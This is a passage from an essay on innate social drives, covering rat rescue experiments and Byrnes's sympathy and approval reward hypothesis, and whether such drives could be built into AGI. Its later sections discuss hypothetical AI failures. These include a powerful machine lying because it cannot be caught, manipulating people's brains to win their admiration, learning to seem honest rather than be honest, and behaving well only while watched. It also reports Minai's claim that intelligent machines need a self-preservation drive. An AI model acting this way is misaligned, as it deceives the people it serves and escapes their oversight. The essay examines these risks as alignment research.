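Two weeks with a single black-and-white rat was enough to make most white rats help other members of that strain, including strangers. Without this result, the first four rows would suggest an inborn preference for white rats.

For the last two rows, the researchers moved newborn white pups into black-and-white litters within about a day of birth. Most of these pups had one white littermate for the first week, before their eyes opened, and then saw no white rats until the test at two months old. As adults, they helped black-and-white strangers but mostly not white ones, even though they were white themselves. Only one freed a white stranger, and it was the only one that had been with another white pup after its eyes opened.

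This separates the tendency to help a trapped companion, which may well be innate, from learning which animals count as companions. The two are easy to confuse in a child. Imprinting in goslings also combines an innate tendency with learning about whom to direct it at. A genome could therefore supply concern for others without specifying who the others are. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to raise a machine among people, though the machine would still need the tendency to help.

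But the groups were very small. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues compared 1 of 8 with 5 of 8 using a chi-square test, which gave a 0.04 probability of so large a difference arising by chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small better, gives about 0.12. The result looks more convincing alongside the other rows of the table, since rats helped familiar strains in 34 of 47 cases and unfamiliar ones in 5 of 24.

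The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, and those that learned to open the door did so on about the eighth day, compared with the fourth or fifth for the other rats. The experiment included no white pups fostered by white mothers, so these differences could have come from being fostered or from growing up with another strain. But anxiety can't easily explain why fostered rats helped one strain and not the other.

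*In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, describes another team's work in which adolescent rats treated their own group and outsiders alike, and only adults favoured their own group. Rats may therefore start out fairly willing to help anyone and become more selective as they grow up. If so, they learn whom not to help as well as whom to help.

### Do the rats just want company?

The main rival explanation is that a rat opens the door because it wants contact with the rat inside. Liu and colleagues have since found a circuit in mice that could drive this desire for contact.

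In 2011, Ben-Ami Bartal's group tried to rule out a desire for social contact as the motive by letting the trapped rat escape only into a separate arena. Nine free rats kept opening the door for a cagemate for about four weeks in these conditions, but stopped when the tube was empty. However, all nine had already spent 12 days in the ordinary version of the experiment, in which opening the door did bring contact. When critics began with the separated version, the rats didn't learn to open the door. The critics also found that trapped rats, once used to the tube, often went back into it, so being in it may not distress a rat for long.

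The two sides have had a similar argument about rats in water. In an earlier experiment, rats had opened a door to let a soaked companion onto dry ground, but left it shut when the companion's side was dry. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues (2023) confirmed that rats prefer to release a wet rat over a dry one. But in five further experiments, they traced this preference to the rewards the releasing rat got from contact with the other rat and from being near the pool.

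*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports a better test of motive. Rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, still opened a tube to get chocolate but didn't free a trapped cagemate. Since they were still able to open the tube, the drug seems to have removed their reason for freeing the cagemate. The researchers conclude that a rat has to be upset by its companion's distress in order to help. This is evidence against the idea that rats free cagemates simply because they want company, unless the drug also makes them less interested in company. But it suggests that rats may help to relieve their own distress, in which case getting away from the cagemate could satisfy them just as well.

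Habit may also contribute. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found that rats with practice at freeing a trapped companion kept opening the tube when it was empty, which conflicts with the 2011 result. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats already taught to open the door opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than when the tube was empty, so habit isn't the whole explanation. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the tube itself.

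It seems that several motives are at work and that nobody has separated them properly. There is good evidence that other rats matter to a rat, but much weaker evidence that it wants them to be better off, and not just to have company or feel calmer itself.

### Sharing pain in the human brain

Researchers can't switch neurons on and off in healthy people to study these circuits, so they mostly rely on brain scans. In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women while either the woman or her partner received a painful shock to the hand. The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex became more active in both cases. The brain regions that register where and how a shock is felt responded mainly to the woman's own pain.

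This could be the overlap between self and other that Millidge proposed, or it could come from two different groups of neurons in the same region, which can look like one because a brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons. In 2016, Anjali Krishnan, Tor Wager and colleagues found that the detailed pattern of activity for a person's own pain differed from the pattern for seeing others in pain.

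Even a perfect overlap wouldn't show that the response is innate. Adults have spent decades getting hurt and watching others get hurt, often while hearing them cry out, and could have learned the connection. Experience does change the response. In 2007, Yawei Cheng and colleagues showed people pictures of needles going into skin, and the brain regions that reacted in most viewers didn't react in doctors who practised acupuncture.

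### From a trapped rat to an unguarded cookie

The rodent experiments make it plausible that evolution can build drives directed at other animals, and that such drives can start from simple triggers like touch or the presence of a pup. Explaining how these drives could lead a girl to leave the toy car alone requires several more steps.

A trapped rat is right there, moving and sometimes calling, whereas the owner of the car has gone home. For the instinct to prevent the theft, the thought of the owner has to produce much of the effect that the sight of her would. In the cookie model, suppose that making somebody cry in front of you is worth −1.2, and that a fraction $f$ of this remains when you only imagine it. The gain from a theft that nobody will ever discover is then

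$$1 - 1.2f$$

This is below zero only if $f$ exceeds about 0.83. A child could be very upset by other people's tears and still steal from people who aren't there. Thought assessors might keep $f$ high, but nobody has found circuits that do this for an absent victim.

The victim may also be a stranger. Voles comfort only animals they know, and rats mostly ignore rats of strains they have never lived with. A girl with instincts like these might never steal from her sister but still take things from a child at another nursery. Families and schools would have to extend her concern to strangers, much as white rats began helping unfamiliar black-and-white rats after living with one for two weeks.

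Many people won't take the sweet even when the shop will never miss it and there is no distress to respond to. Their restraint is closer to the norm psychology that Carruthers describes, and none of these rodent experiments tests for anything like it. In a closer test, a rat could take food from another rat's store while the owner was away, with no chance of being caught, and researchers would measure whether it took less from an owner it had lived with. If it did, they could switch off the circuits for company and for distress one at a time to find out which had restrained it.

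## Which built-in drives might produce human values, and could an AI have them

When a girl alone in a room doesn't touch a classmate's toy car, nobody is there to look hurt or angry. If an innate drive holds her back, it must be responding to one of her own thoughts. It is hard to see how evolution could have built a drive that does this, because she learned everything the thought consists of after birth.

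Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and Turner raised the same difficulty about the genome. Suppose an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you're stupid. The remark stings, although the genome can't have connected an unpleasant feeling to whatever pattern of brain activity stands for "Rita thinks I'm stupid".

The brain can't simply learn the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs some signal of when it was right. The body supplies one for hunger. Some neurons in the hypothalamus respond when an animal is undernourished, and they make food rewarding, slow growth and dull pain. But nothing in the body measures whether Rita respects you. Byrnes admits that one possible answer is that the cortex doesn't learn its concepts from scratch, but he thinks he can solve the problem without it.

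### From a face to a thought

Byrnes sketches his solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He starts with goslings as a practice case, though he warns that he hasn't read much about them. Goslings imprint between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. On his account, a crude detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like, even a boot or a box. While it is active, a second circuit learns to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. After those few hours the learning stops, and the circuit keeps responding to that particular goose or object. Its output travels along a path specified by the genome, so innate circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close to its mother without the genome having to contain a picture of her.

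In a human baby, the crude detectors would respond to faces, voices, the way people move and gentle touch. A thought assessor then learns to predict when these detectors will respond. Byrnes thinks the amygdala does some of this learning. The assessor might respond at first to a face, later to footsteps on the stairs, and eventually to just the thought of somebody. The older, innate parts of the brain then receive a signal that means "thinking about a person", although the genome specified none of the thoughts that trigger it. The assessor's learning pauses when nobody is there, so it doesn't learn to ignore absent people.

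The innate circuits also need a signal of what the other person is feeling. When you watch a man get punched in the stomach, your brain represents the event in a way that overlaps with "my stomach is getting punched", so the circuit that has learned to predict your own cringing responds weakly. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It takes a fraction of a second and you can't prevent it, much as you can't look at a chair without recognising it. If the simulation occurs together with the signal for thinking about a person, the innate circuits can use it as information about his feelings.

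This is the same overlap that Millidge thinks produces empathy by itself. For Byrnes, the overlap only supplies information, and a separate innate circuit determines whether the response is a reward or a penalty. If you are miserable and notice somebody laughing at you, for example, the echo of their amusement doesn't cheer you up. The response can also be unkind, and Byrnes suspects that nearly all social instincts, cruel as well as kind, use these brief echoes.

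### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes proposes that a few cell groups in the hypothalamus turn these echoes into rewards, though nobody has identified the cells. The effect depends on whether the brain currently treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person's feelings are about you.

| | How the other person feels in general | How the other person feels about you |
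|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy reward*: their pleasure is pleasant to you and their suffering unpleasant | *Approval reward*: it is pleasant if they think well of you and unpleasant if they don't |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude reward*: their suffering is pleasant | *Provocation reward*: it is pleasant to annoy them |

Sympathy reward makes people want to help their friends, but it also gives them a reason not to notice suffering. Somebody who can't bear to think about a beggar can give him money or cross the road to avoid him. Byrnes thinks that people often, without meaning to, stop seeing others as people because it feels better.

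Approval reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It is also stronger with people who excite or impress you, so a compliment from your hero feels better than one from somebody you find dull. It occurs more weakly when you only imagine how somebody would see you. Byrnes guesses that most people do this thousands of times a day, hardly noticing, and he thinks the result is what we call pride. He uses it to explain why people save money. Somebody who gives up spending now to buy a car in three months already enjoys thinking of herself as a sensible person, and she has probably told her friends that she is saving.

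### A cookie that nobody will miss

Suppose a five-year-old is alone with a cookie jar so full that nobody would miss one. Sympathy reward does little to stop her from taking a cookie, because taking it makes nobody unhappy. Sympathy reward would discourage her more if it were the last cookie and her brother was looking forward to it.

Approval reward could stop her in either case. As she considers taking the cookie, she pictures her mother seeing her do it. This activates the signal for thinking about a person, and the imagined frown produces a faint echo of displeasure. The innate circuit turns this into a real penalty while she is still deciding, which is the guilt term in the cookie model. To use invented numbers, if each such thought carries a penalty of 0.4 and she has it when she fetches a chair, lifts the lid and wipes away the crumbs, her total guilt is 1.2. That outweighs a cookie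 worth 1, even if she has no chance of getting caught.

An ordinary reinforcement learner also predicts its mother's reactions, but it predicts what she *will* do. If she doesn't notice a theft, the learner finds out that this sort of theft goes unpunished. The girl's penalty depends on what her mother *would* feel if she saw the theft, so when a theft goes unnoticed, the girl has no reason to revise her prediction.

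The weakest step in this account is the assumption that a child about to steal will picture her mother watching. She could just as easily picture her mother upstairs and content, which would be more accurate. Byrnes answers that imagining how we look to others becomes a compulsive habit because it so often brings a little pleasure. But a habit that people keep up for pleasure should weaken when it starts to hurt, and the child would then have a reason to think about something else. The account can explain guilt as well as pride only if the thought of her mother comes to her whether she wants it or not.

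If Byrnes is right, approval reward also helps explain why people internalise only some of the rules they get punished for breaking. The prisoner in his earlier example doesn't admire the guards, and an escape would impress his friends. The same drive could make a boy steal if the older boys he looks up to are proud of stealing. Kochanska's fearless children also fit this explanation, since they tended to adopt their mothers' rules when the relationship was warm. A child punished by somebody whose opinion doesn't matter to them would learn only what that person punishes.

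Approval reward also changes what a learner gets from watching others. If a learner with no social drives watches Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns only facts. If it has approval reward and admires Ahmed, it can start to want to queue because Ahmed would approve.

### Testing the hypothesis

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls his account a hypothesis, and he chose its parts partly because they would explain behaviour he already believed in. He also argues by elimination, since he can't think of any other way to build most social instincts. That argument is weak evidence, because somebody else may think of one.

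The most direct test would be to look for a group of cells in the hypothalamus that receives the proposed signals, then switch those cells off and see whether an animal stops responding to an absent companion. Rodents may not have approval reward, though, and the human hypothalamus is too small and deep for ordinary brain scans to show much detail.

In 2011, Jared Piazza, Jesse Bering and Gordon Ingram secretly filmed children aged five to nine playing a difficult game alone. They had told some of the children that an invisible person called Princess Alice was in the room. Children who believed in her cheated less. This shows that an observer doesn't have to be visible to reduce cheating, but the children who believed in Princess Alice may have cheated less because they expected to get caught.

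Pictures of eyes might avoid this problem, because adults know that a poster can't see them. In a 2006 experiment, Melissa Bateson and colleagues found that people put more money in an honesty box for drinks when a picture of eyes hung above it. Later work is inconsistent. A pooled analysis in 2017 found that such pictures don't make people more generous, while another in 2019 found that they reduce antisocial behaviour.

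A better test would ask some children to think about a person they admire and others about a person they dislike, then leave each child alone with a temptation. The children would know that the person they thought about could never find out what they did. Unlike fear of getting caught, approval reward predicts that thinking about the admired person should affect children's behavior more, and that it should make them more likely to cheat if that person cheats happily.

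Differences between people could also help test Byrnes's view. He thinks sociopaths have very weak sympathy and approval rewards, and that a separate drive makes some of them crave dominance. If a single circuit produces both sympathy reward and approval reward, the two should tend to be strong or weak together. Finding many people who are deeply upset by others' suffering but have never cared what anyone thought of them would be evidence against his view.

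### Building the drives into a machine

An AI that learns by reinforcement will have these drives only if somebody writes them into its reward function. Byrnes summarises what he would like to see in a formula:

$$\text{suitable social instincts} + \text{suitable experience} = \text{an AI with prosocial values}$$

He calls the result a social-instinct AGI and contrasts it with a controlled AGI, whose designers choose a goal and try to install it. The designers of a social-instinct AGI wouldn't know exactly what goals it would end up with. They would trust it because they understood the process that formed its values, as parents trust a well-brought-up daughter without knowing all her goals.

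For the drives to work, the machine needs its own version of each step in Byrnes's account. Detecting faces and voices is easy, since existing software does it well. The machine also needs internal signals for human emotions that its reward function can read. Byrnes says that a complete model of human emotions would help but that nobody has one, and he isn't sure whether our partial knowledge would be enough. The signals must also come on for the right things. The machine may spend its resources on the happiness of teddy bears if the signals come on too readily, and it may care about any people they miss as little as most of us care about bacteria.

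Byrnes is less sure about the experience, and doubts that a family upbringing would be practical, because a machine might think much faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it could live through 20 years in about a week, but 2,000 hours of conversation with its parents would take 12 weeks of nonstop talking. He would rather have it watch videos of people, perhaps labelled to show who deserves admiration. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that in most cultures adults seldom teach children directly and children learn mainly by watching. But those children also lived among the people they watched, who fed, teased and scolded them.

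### The case for letting values develop

In their 2017 paper *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety*, David Jilk and colleagues suggest raising an AI in a family once it has social instincts. They also argue that a machine modelled on the brain may need social drives to become intelligent at all. A child who wants to be with people gets years of teaching from them, which the chess program in the loving family missed because it had no such desire. If they are right, companies would have a commercial reason to include social drives, and safety would cost them less.

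It also makes sense to let a machine develop its values in stages because nobody can write down what kindness requires in every situation, and a machine that knows almost nothing couldn't understand the instructions anyway. One of Byrnes's readers imagines a chain of instincts that become active at different ages. A newborn's interest in eyes and voices helps her form the concept of a person. The next instinct builds on that concept, and she learns to tell her family from strangers. An instinct that responds to something as complicated as a rival winning a trophy could work only much later. Designers would specify a simple trigger for each stage and let the machine learn the rest from experience.

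Development would also give people time to correct mistakes while the machine was still weak. But the finished machine would depend on its early experiences, and designers might not discover an error in the first stage until all the later stages had been built on it.

### Mothers, guardrails and trained animals

Better-known researchers have made similar but less detailed proposals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI needs "maternal instincts". He doesn't expect people to keep control of machines much cleverer than themselves. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, because evolution equipped her to respond to its crying. He said he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI.

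Mice offer some support, since their hypothalamus contains a switch for parental care. But the switch isn't always on, and a mother cares mostly for her own young. Designers would have to make a machine always treat all of humanity as its young. A baby also has limited control over its mother. She gets up at night when it cries, but she takes scissors away from it even if it protests. A motherly machine might similarly look after people well without letting them decide anything important. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

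Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Hinton that he had been recommending something like this for years. He wants engineers to build AI that can only pursue objectives people give it, within guardrails it can't remove. He named submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails, along with many simple ones, such as not running people over, and compared them to instincts in animals.

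LeCun's guardrails face the symbol grounding problem. Engineers can't write a test for empathy the way they can write one for whether a car is about to hit somebody. Cameras and other sensors supply the evidence for a collision, but the machine will represent people and their feelings in patterns it hasn't learned yet. Byrnes at least tries to say what the code would do.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that a machine can be both generally intelligent and fully obedient. He thinks a generally intelligent machine needs drives of its own, beginning with self-preservation, and that these give rise to others, including a drive for dominance. He would settle for behaviour that almost everybody finds acceptable almost all the time, which is what we expect from decent people and trained animals. That standard may be reasonable for one household robot, but it is less reassuring for a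 machine that might run in millions of copies, because they could all misbehave at once.

### Leaving out the spite

Human social instincts include some that nobody would want in a machine. Byrnes thinks engineers could remove much of the nastiness by permanently fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The machine would then never enjoy anybody's suffering. It could still oppose a bully, because it would sympathise with the victim and could work out that somebody has to stop the bullying.

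He thinks a machine that recognises other people's feelings by drawing on its own might fail to notice spite if it has never felt it. He suggests that the machine may need a small amount of spite, perhaps only during training. Other researchers suspect that good and bad motives are harder to separate than this, since someone who loves her neighbour may therefore hate the man who killed him.

A good drive can also cause harm if it acts without the others. A powerful machine with only sympathy reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to a bed and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on approval reward to prevent this, because a machine that cared what people thought of it would respect their wish to live differently. He doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

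### What great power might do

People mostly live among others who are about as powerful as they are and can punish them. Several of Byrnes's readers doubt that human kindness would survive without such peers, citing corrupt rulers and the way people treat animals they don't keep as pets.

Byrnes has argued both sides of the worry in his notes. He is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he often imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. There is always at least a slight chance that he would be caught. A machine far cleverer than everyone else could be certain that it wouldn't be, so imagining it might no longer deter the machine from lying. Approval reward might even make such a machine more dangerous, because if it wanted people to admire it, the surest way would be to alter their brains so that they couldn't help it.

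But Byrnes notices that he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he is right, so fear of disapproval can't be his whole motive. He thinks the larger part is pride in being honest. People also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them. A cartoon character can't punish anybody or be brainwashed. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up properly.

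Byrnes would rather begin with a machine that dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things than with one that wants approval. A machine that wants approval from a man called Hugh will probably learn to seem honest to Hugh before it learns to be honest, because Hugh reacts to how it seems. A social drive would then have produced the same rule against being caught. Byrnes compares the machine he prefers to a man who loves the taste of wine, comes to admire other people who know about wine, and finally takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. The machine might come to be proud of honesty in the same way.

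He describes the resulting AI as a disagreeable nerd that tells people the truth about the dangers of AI. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem worse. The plan depends on several steps he hasn't worked out, and it would produce honesty more directly than kindness or respect for other people's toys.

Designers could study part of the problem in simulation. One of Byrnes's fellow researchers suggests training groups of agents with very different amounts of computing power and checking whether the strong ones stay considerate of the weak ones. Mao and colleagues' experiment with a tall agent and its less able neighbour was a small step toward this.

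### A mind outside the human range

A machine won't have a child's body or grow up at a child's speed, and its makers will probably have copied only some of the human instincts, so they can't rely on their experience with people to predict its behaviour. Byrnes hopes that understanding a fifth of the circuitry might be enough to get four-fifths of the social behaviour, but he borrows this rule of thumb without evidence that it applies here. To predict what the machine will do, its makers would need a theory of how each instinct combines with experience, and Byrnes says the textbook containing that theory hasn't been written.

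An AI's greater intelligence might itself affect its values. Byrnes sees no obvious connection between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and kind, while William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, spent his later years promoting racist theories. But even the cleverest people are fairly close to the rest of us in intelligence. Another researcher suspects that our mental limits help form our morals, so a design that is trustworthy at human level might not be trustworthy with ten times the resources.

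A learning machine also keeps changing its concepts, so its drives have to adapt. The gosling's circuit stops learning after a few hours, which works because a goose looks much the same for the rest of the season. But a machine's idea of a person might change completely as it learns, and a detector that had stopped learning could end up responding to the wrong things. A detector that keeps learning can also go wrong. Byrnes considers a rule that updates the detector to 100% whenever it is 95% sure it has found a person. He thinks this might keep the detector accurate, or might gradually teach it to respond to noise. Minai similarly warns that a lifetime of learning could erase any "factory settings" for good behaviour.

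Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and adds that humanity faces the same choice. People's moral reactions also change as they learn about the world, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which changes will be improvements.

### Yudkowsky's doubt about gradient descent

Yudkowsky told Alexander that he saw no reason for gradient descent to find the instincts that evolution gave people. Byrnes's proposal partly avoids this objection because engineers would write the drives themselves, as they already write reward functions, and use a learning algorithm only for what a child learns during her life.

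One of Byrnes's readers suggested letting a computer search for good reward functions in simulated societies. Byrnes replied that a search can't help if all the candidate functions are bad, and that all of today's candidates would be. Once researchers have found the right kind of drives, he does expect to need trial and error to set the strength of each. Even then, agents that evolved kindness in a simulated society might feel it only for each other and not for people.

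Language models fit Yudkowsky's view less well, because gradient descent produced them and they often behave as if they cared about approval and norms. Byrnes agrees that they behave this way but attributes it to imitation. Optimists see imitation as a way to get the effects of social instincts without understanding them, while pessimists expect the resemblance to break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he doubts that language models will become AGI.

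Yudkowsky's claim that several things would go wrong at once also applies to drives that people write by hand. Suppose engineers copied everything in Byrnes's account except the rule that pauses learning when nobody is present. The imagined frown at first carries a penalty of 1.2, which outweighs the reward of 1 for taking a cookie. If the penalty shrinks by a tenth each time the machine thinks of the theft and no real frown follows, it falls to 1.08 and then to 0.97, so the machine takes the cookie on the third occasion. Its makers could find this fault by leaving a young machine alone in a kitchen with a hidden camera. They would have no such test for a fault that appeared only when the machine was powerful enough that being watched no longer deterred it.
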